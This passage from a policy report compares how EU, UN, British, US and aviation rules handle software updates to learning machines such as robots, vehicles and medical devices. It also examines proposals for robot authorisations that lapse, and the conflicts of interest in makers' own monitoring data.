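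- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The last condition makes the definition narrower than the AI Act's, and better suited to physical changes than to software changes. Suppose an unplanned update makes a warehouse robot fail to detect people more often. The update is a substantial modification if the remedy is a new laser scanner connected to the robot's safety controls, but it may not be if the remedy is to correct the software, even though the update increased the risk just as much. The manufacturer's other duties would still require it to address the danger.

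Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machinery affected. An operator that retrains a robot it has bought may therefore have to produce a risk assessment without access to the original manufacturer's test data. The regulation does not apply to identical safety components that the original manufacturer supplies as spare parts.

According to the European Parliament's summary of the regulation, third-party assessment is compulsory for six categories of machinery, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour" technically and warns that it may cover more than many engineers expect. Even on a narrow reading, the phrase covers a person detector that continues to learn in the warehouse.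 On a broad reading, it also covers a detector whose training ended before the robot was sold, so an outside body would have to assess that detector too.

The regulation's safety requirements also limit what a robot may learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could cause a hazard. A robot could learn a faster route between shelves, for example, but not a shorter safety distance from people.

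### Road vehicles

Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations approve a type of vehicle before makers can sell it. UN Regulation 156 extends this approval process to software updates. The authorities audit how the maker manages updates and issue a certificate that lasts at most three years. For each update, the maker records whether it affects any approved system, such as the brakes or automated driving. If it does, the maker must ask the authority whether the existing approval can be extended. An identification number links each approval to the relevant software.

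The maker therefore decides first whether an update is relevant. If it wrongly classifies one as irrelevant, the authority may not examine the update until the next audit or an accident. The numbering also suits planned releases better than continuous learning. If 10,000 cars each learned from their own journeys, they could soon be running 10,000 different software versions under a single number.

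UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed without the driver's constant attention. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents once the cars are on the road and report critical ones to the approval authority. UN members have also drafted a broader regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in service.

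Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more emphasis on what happens after approval. The Transport Secretary authorises a self-driving vehicle, and a named company remains responsible for how it drives. The vehicle must meet at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The government must monitor the general performance of authorised vehicles and can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. This approach, known as in-use regulation, lets the government respond to changes in the roads as well as in the software. In June 2025 the government said it planned to put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

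### A recall without a new approval

In the United States, federal law does not require approval before a manufacturer sells a vehicle or updates its driving software. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the regulator can intervene if it finds a defect. The manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it and provide a free remedy, but the regulator does not normally approve the remedy beforehand.

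Waymo's remedy in its freeway recall was new software for all 3,871 vehicles, according to the company's filing with the regulator. Waymo started returning to freeways nine days after it began installing the software, and federal law did not require an independent body to test the software in that time.

A software remedy can correct every car in the same way without anyone having to bring thousands of them to a garage. If the correction is inadequate, however, the whole fleet has the same fault. California's later freeway ban, imposed through the state's permit system, made Waymo's return depend on evidence, which the federal recall had not done.

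### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission if a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. A plan for AI software has three parts:

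- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes may affect one another

A similar plan for a hospital delivery robot might allow its maker to retrain the person detector on new images from the same type of camera. The maker could release a new version under the plan only if it detected at least 95% of people overall and at least 93% of wheelchair users. A different camera or a move to outdoor deliveries would need a new approval.

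Such a plan should also require the maker to compare every version with the one that the regulator approved. If each version's detection rate only had to be within one percentage point of the previous version's, ten updates could reduce the rate from 95% to 85% without breaking the rule.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing and the maker tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The plan can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or requiring new test images for the final check.

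*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft. EU law already requires makers of medical devices to monitor them after sale. US makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but how closely they must track an AI device's everyday accuracy depends largely on the conditions of its approval.

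### Aviation

Aviation regulators divide design changes into minor and major ones. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that matter for airworthiness. In Europe, a company with the right approval can usually approve minor changes itself, while the regulator approves most major ones. A very extensive change requires a new certificate for the whole design. Replacing a worn part with an approved identical one is maintenance and does not change the design.

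When a change to an aircraft is significant, the areas it affects must generally meet the latest safety requirements instead of those in force when the aircraft was first certified. Exceptions include cases where meeting the latest requirements would be impractical or would add little to safety.

Engineers can misclassify a change if they judge it by its purpose, because they may miss a side effect like the bug that an update exposed on the Boeing 777.

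The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covers learned components whose training ends before approval and leaves learning during operation for later. An update to a perception component would therefore have to be assessed as a new version of the design, and a network that kept learning in flight would have no established route to approval. The EU's Omnibus requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

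The table compares the systems:

| Rules | Who decides about a change | Main evidence | Is monitoring in service compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, with a notified body for some systems | Technical documents and tests | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
| EU machinery | Whoever modifies the machine, with a notified body for some categories | Risk assessment | For high-risk AI, under requirements due by August 2028 |
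| UN vehicle rules | The maker first, then the approval authority | Update records, audits and tests | Yes, for automated lane keeping |
| Britain's 2024 Act | The Transport Secretary | Evidence of safe driving before and after authorisation | Yes, including by the government |
| US federal vehicle rules | The maker, unless the regulator finds a defect | The maker's own certification | Makers must report safety defects |
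| US medical devices | The maker first, then the FDA | A new submission or an approved change plan | Makers must report serious harm |
| Aviation | The regulator or an approved company | Analysis, tests and inspections | Makers must report dangerous failures |

### Approval that lapses

Under most of these rules, an approval remains in force until somebody changes or withdraws it. In *ARC*, Tord Eide and Einar Holt (2026) of the company Wybe Labs instead propose an authorisation that lapses when a robot's performance no longer supports it. They describe three layers of assessment. The first tests the AI model, the second tests the complete robot, and the third authorises one robot to do one type of task at one site. A robot authorised to carry meals in a care home would need a separate authorisation to do so in a private house.

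The authorisation begins as provisional. In their example, the meal robot first works under supervision and can earn more independence if it meets these conditions:

- at least 400 hours of supervised operation
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of its behaviour
- the correct fallback procedure in at least 98% of cases
- no unresolved incident involving an injury or near miss

If the robot's performance later falls below the required level, its authorisation is suspended and it automatically loses one level of independence. A minor injury also suspends the authorisation, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it. Robots that learn on site cannot reach as high a level of independence as robots whose software is fixed or changes only through tested releases.

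The 400 hours are too few to show that a robot meets the permitted intervention rate. The limit of 0.25 per 100 hours allows one intervention in that time. But if interventions occur independently, a robot that averages one every 100 hours, four times the limit, has a 9% chance of passing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is within the limit, the operator would need about 1,200 hours without any interventions. Eide and Holt acknowledge that their thresholds have not been validated and that ARC is not a recognised way to comply with any law. Their company also developed the tests and authorisation scheme used in the second and third layers.

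Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, describe how to monitor the robot after authorisation. They treat the certified bounds as a region, B, and measure how far the robot's present state, S(t), is from it:

Δ(t) = the shortest distance from S(t) to B

If B allows stopping distances of up to 0.5 metres, a robot that stops in 0.4 metres has a Δ of zero, and one that stops in 0.8 metres has a Δ of 0.3 metres. The calculation is much harder with several measurements. If the robot also misses 2% more people than permitted, someone has to decide how many metres of stopping distance that is worth. Eide and Holt leave this choice open and say that, in practice, Δ would be a set of separate indicators.

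The proposed response depends on what has changed. If the robot has changed, it loses some of its permissions. If its surroundings have gradually changed, the original tests may no longer be relevant, so the site needs recertification or a new description of its permitted conditions. Permissions can be reduced automatically, but only people can expand them. A robot that loses an authorisation mid-task should first reach a safe state.

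ARC-2 has not been tested on real or simulated robots. Eide and Holt give no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how often a safe robot would lose its authorisation or an unsafe one would keep it.

### Should a maker's own data keep an approval alive?

The main argument for using a maker's monitoring data is that a fleet produces far more evidence than any test before approval. Suppose a fault occurs once in 50,000 hours. A 3,000-hour test has only a 6% chance of revealing it, but 1,000 robots working day and night have a 97% chance of encountering it within a week. The data is also current and comes from customers' sites.

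Monitoring data could also make it safer to allow improvements. A regulator that sees reliable results soon after each update can approve a wider plan of changes than one that must wait for accident reports. Without such a plan, manufacturers may postpone useful corrections because each one requires a lengthy submission.

The main objection is that the maker loses money if its own data ends the approval. The maker often decides what counts as a failure, which records to keep and when an investigation is complete. It can make the results look better without falsifying anything. If a robot fails 1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones, an equal mix gives a failure rate of 3%. If the maker shifts the mix to 90% easy tasks, the rate falls to 1.4%, although the robot has not improved. Eide and Holt give this kind of shift as one reason people should review improved results before expanding a robot's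 permissions.

They also warn that someone could falsify the monitoring signals, either to hide a fault or to force a robot to stop. If suspensions are permanent, operators have a reason to avoid detecting problems. ARC-2 therefore lets a suspended robot return to service through human approval of its actions, a supervised trial and an audit. A robot whose authorisation was revoked must also be certified again, with new tests that cover the original failure.

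The methods for judging such data are not well developed either. Mirto and colleagues surveyed 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems, and classified 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about whether a system remains valid over time. These counts do not measure the quality of the papers, but they suggest that a regulator would have few established methods to choose from.

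An independent certifier reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that needs a notified body can usually choose which one to use, and a body that depends on fees from providers may hesitate to be stricter than its competitors. An independent certifier also needs enough information to judge a change. MCAS, an automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. During the aircraft's development, engineers had greatly increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. An international review in 2019 found that the US regulator had received information about the system in fragments, which made it hard to recognise the effects of such changes.

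The objections are much weaker when monitoring data can only narrow an approval. A maker has little reason to invent failures, so a regulator can safely restrict a product automatically when results are bad. Good results need more scrutiny because they keep the product on the market. Before relying on them, the regulator should define failure in advance, have direct access to the original records, and check a random sample of tasks, including those the maker recorded as successful.
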